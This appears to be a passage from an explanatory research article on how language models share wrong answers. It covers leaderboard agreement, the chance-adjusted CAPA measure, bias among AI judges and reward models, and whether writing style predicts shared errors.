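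|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of the models contributed. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that listed architectures consistently.

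More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, regardless of developer. The regression predicts that this agreement will be 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy than for two models of average accuracy.

Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,000, so chance can't explain the match.

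For ordinary pairs, random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of those who make a mistake and two others attract 15% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). The study includes no human test-takers, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the questions themselves.

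Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. If 2% of the key is wrong, those questions can account for at most 4% of the errors of a model that scores 50%, but up to 20% of the errors of a model that scores 90%. Accurate models will often give the same correct answer to those questions, which the leaderboard will count as a shared mistake.

Agreement between models can have consequences outside exams, such as in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole difference.

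### A similarity measure adjusted for chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to allow for this. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. Then average the totals over all questions.
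2. Calculate the agreement expected from two independent models. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, this is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).
3. Calculate (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose both models give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement.

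Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which is consistent with shared tuning data or raters influencing the models. However, CAPA, the similarity measure, assumes that a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, so it can also rise when models choose the same tempting wrong option.

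### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct solutions. They calculated CAPA separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models deserve higher marks, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

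Shared wrong answers can produce this bias even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, a model is right 70% of the time, and the judge's answers are used as the key. If their errors are independent and each question has four options, the model will score 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3/3, or 64%, which is below its actual accuracy of 70%. If the model repeats every one of the judge's mistakes, it will score 80%.

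Kim and colleagues found such inflation when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

### Newer evidence from other tasks

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds correlated errors in another kind of task, with an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By the formula for the effective number of independent models, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

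The correlation is higher in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where models made rough estimates of quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Unlike on the leaderboards, models from the same family did not have clearly more correlated errors than other models. Shared training text or features of the questions could cause the correlation. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions made little difference.

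*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those forecasters answered different questions.

Forecasting errors can also be correlated because they are measured against the same outcome. Suppose an error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a random half of the events happen. Their errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, even though the forecasters share no information. A comparison with people on the same questions would show how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from the models.

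### Could style and errors share a cause?

All these studies compare answers, and none measures how similarly the models write. The same cause could make models both write alike and fail alike. If two developers train on the same web pages, their models may learn the same false claims and phrases. Distillation can pass on a teacher model's layout and its faulty reasoning. Raters who like confident answers could lead several models to write confidently and to guess when they should admit ignorance.

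Writing style and errors are probably linked to some extent, because models from the same family tend to have similar grammar and models from the same company agree more often on wrong answers. Similar style might therefore predict shared errors only because it indicates which models are related.

However, two models can write alike and still fail on different questions, because style and errors can have separate causes. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, but its layout and stock phrases can come from a small set of fine-tuning examples. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the two models' writing became hard to tell apart, but this would not have given them the same knowledge of chemistry.

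Models that write differently can still fail alike. A system prompt can make one copy of a model terse and another chatty without changing what either has learned. A misleading question can also lead unrelated writers to the same mistake. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people, whatever their writing style, answer that the ball costs 10 cents instead of 5.

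### Compression distance and shared wrong answers

No published study appears to have compared a standard stylistic distance, such as Burrows's Delta, with agreement on wrong answers. The closest is Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They collected 50 answers per model from 38 models to each of the Artificial Hivemind study's 100 open-ended requests. They tested whether the distance between two models' answers predicted how often the models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

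Their distance uses data compression, which shortens a file by exploiting its repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of answer *x*, and *xy* is the two answers joined together, the distance is:

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Answers that share many patterns compress better together, so the distance between them is smaller.

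To separate patterns from differences in length and characters, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer and measured the distances again. They then calculated how much further apart the real answers were than expected from the shuffled ones. The table shows how each distance correlated with shared wrong answers, after controlling for the two models' average accuracy and the difference in their accuracy. A negative number means that models whose answers differed more shared fewer mistakes.

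| Distance between open-ended answers | Correlation with shared wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Compression distance | +0.10 |
| Compression distance after shuffling | +0.15 |
| Compression distance, adjusted for shuffling | −0.15 |
| Distance in meaning, from embeddings | −0.02 |

The choice of stylistic measure can therefore reverse the result. Shuffled answers keep their length, letters, punctuation and formatting symbols, all of which stylometry uses. Models that differed more in these features shared slightly more mistakes. The adjusted distance depends on order, including repeated phrases and sentence patterns, and models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer mistakes.

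When Tieman and Markou also controlled for meaning, the correlation for the adjusted distance strengthened to −0.22 and was negative on all ten sets of questions. With two better embedding models, it was −0.13 and −0.11. Squaring these values suggests that the adjusted distance accounts for roughly 1% to 5% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared mistakes. The correlation also depended on the compressor. With the common program gzip, it was only −0.07 and could have been due to chance.

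A stricter analysis removed each model's average from both the distances and the shared mistakes, so that one unusual model couldn't create the link. The correlation was then −0.26, and gzip gave a similar result.

Another comparison used only the first four characters of models' replies to short mathematical prompts. It was meant to reveal models' ancestry, but with chat models it mostly measures how they open a reply, for example with "Certainly". On its own, it had almost no correlation with shared mistakes (+0.02).

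The adjusted distance only partly measures style. Two answers that compare time to a river share phrases because they share an idea, and embeddings may not fully remove the effect of content. The researchers also didn't control for the developer, so part of the link between writing alike and failing alike may come from related models.

The practical benefit was modest. Tieman and Markou selected the 200 groups of five models with the most varied adjusted distances and compared them with groups of similar accuracy. By majority vote, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. The selected groups gave 72.4 correct answers per 100, while the best single model in each group averaged 84.7.

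### A direct test of style against errors

A more direct test would use a standard stylistic distance and allow for the developer:

1. Collect open-ended answers from at least several dozen models, on topics unrelated to the test questions. Calculate Delta for every pair and put the results in a table with one row and one column per model.
2. Have the same models answer the test questions. In a second table, record how often each pair chooses the same wrong answer, minus the rate expected from their accuracy and from how tempting each option is to other models.
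3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables over all pairs.
4. Shuffle the model names in one table, so that whole rows and columns move together, and recalculate the correlation. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

Step 4 is a permutation test that must shuffle models rather than pairs, because each model belongs to many pairs. For example, if company X made models A and B, and company Y made models C and D, then model A belongs to the pairs AB, AC and AD.

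| Pairs | Delta | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 0.4 | 60% |
| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | 1.0 | 40% |

The correlation between Delta and shared mistakes is a perfect −1, but it is no evidence of a link. The correct p-value is 1 in 3, because eight of the 24 ways to reassign the four names keep the same partners together. Treating the six pairs as independent would wrongly give 1 in 15.

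In the example, neither Delta nor the rate of shared mistakes varies among pairs from different companies, so Delta doesn't help predict shared mistakes once we know who made the models. A full analysis would use regression to account for whether two models share a developer or base model, their average accuracy, and their differences in accuracy and size. The researcher would subtract the part of Delta that these factors predict, then shuffle the model names in the table of remaining values.

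Reporting results with and without the control for developer would be useful. The simple correlation would show whether style is a useful warning sign when a model's origins are unknown, and the controlled one would show whether style adds information when the developer is known. Neither would show the cause, because data shared across companies could still affect both style and errors.

The way models take the test can also create false patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. Within a single model, a shared random seed or shared worked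 examples also produced patterns that independent answers did not have. The test should therefore rotate the options, use independent seeds and leave out near-duplicate models.

Researchers could then test whether writing alike causes models to fail alike. They could fine-tune several unrelated models on texts that share a style but contain no new facts, and check whether the models share more wrong answers than before. If their writing became more alike but their errors didn't, similar style would be a poor guide to whether models make the same mistakes.

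### When style causes the mistake

Style can directly cause an AI judge to fail by leading it to choose the worse of two answers because it sounds right. Fein and colleagues showed this with reward models, which act as judges during preference tuning, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a wrong answer that expressed doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

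Because all five reward models had this bias, they would tend to make the same mistakes on the same answers. Three of them share a training method, so the five are not independent examples. However, a shared preference can weaken a panel even if its members are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose three judges each choose the worse answer 10% of the time, independently. The majority will then be wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose that in one comparison out of ten, the worse answer has a style that all three like, and each judge chooses it 60% of the time. Each judge's overall error rate rises to 15%. If errors at that rate were independent, the majority would be wrong 6.1% of the time, but the shared preference raises this to 9%.

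The reward models' slight preferences for particular models' styles could have the same effect. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against doubt by removing one pattern from the reward models' internal activity, but they consider the sensitivity to models' styles too complex for that method.

Researchers could test whether style or a shared mistake misleads a judge by taking answers whose correctness they know and rewriting each one in the styles of several models without changing its claims. If the judge's verdict changed with the style, the style would be responsible. If the judge approved the same wrong claims in every style, it would more likely share the mistake.
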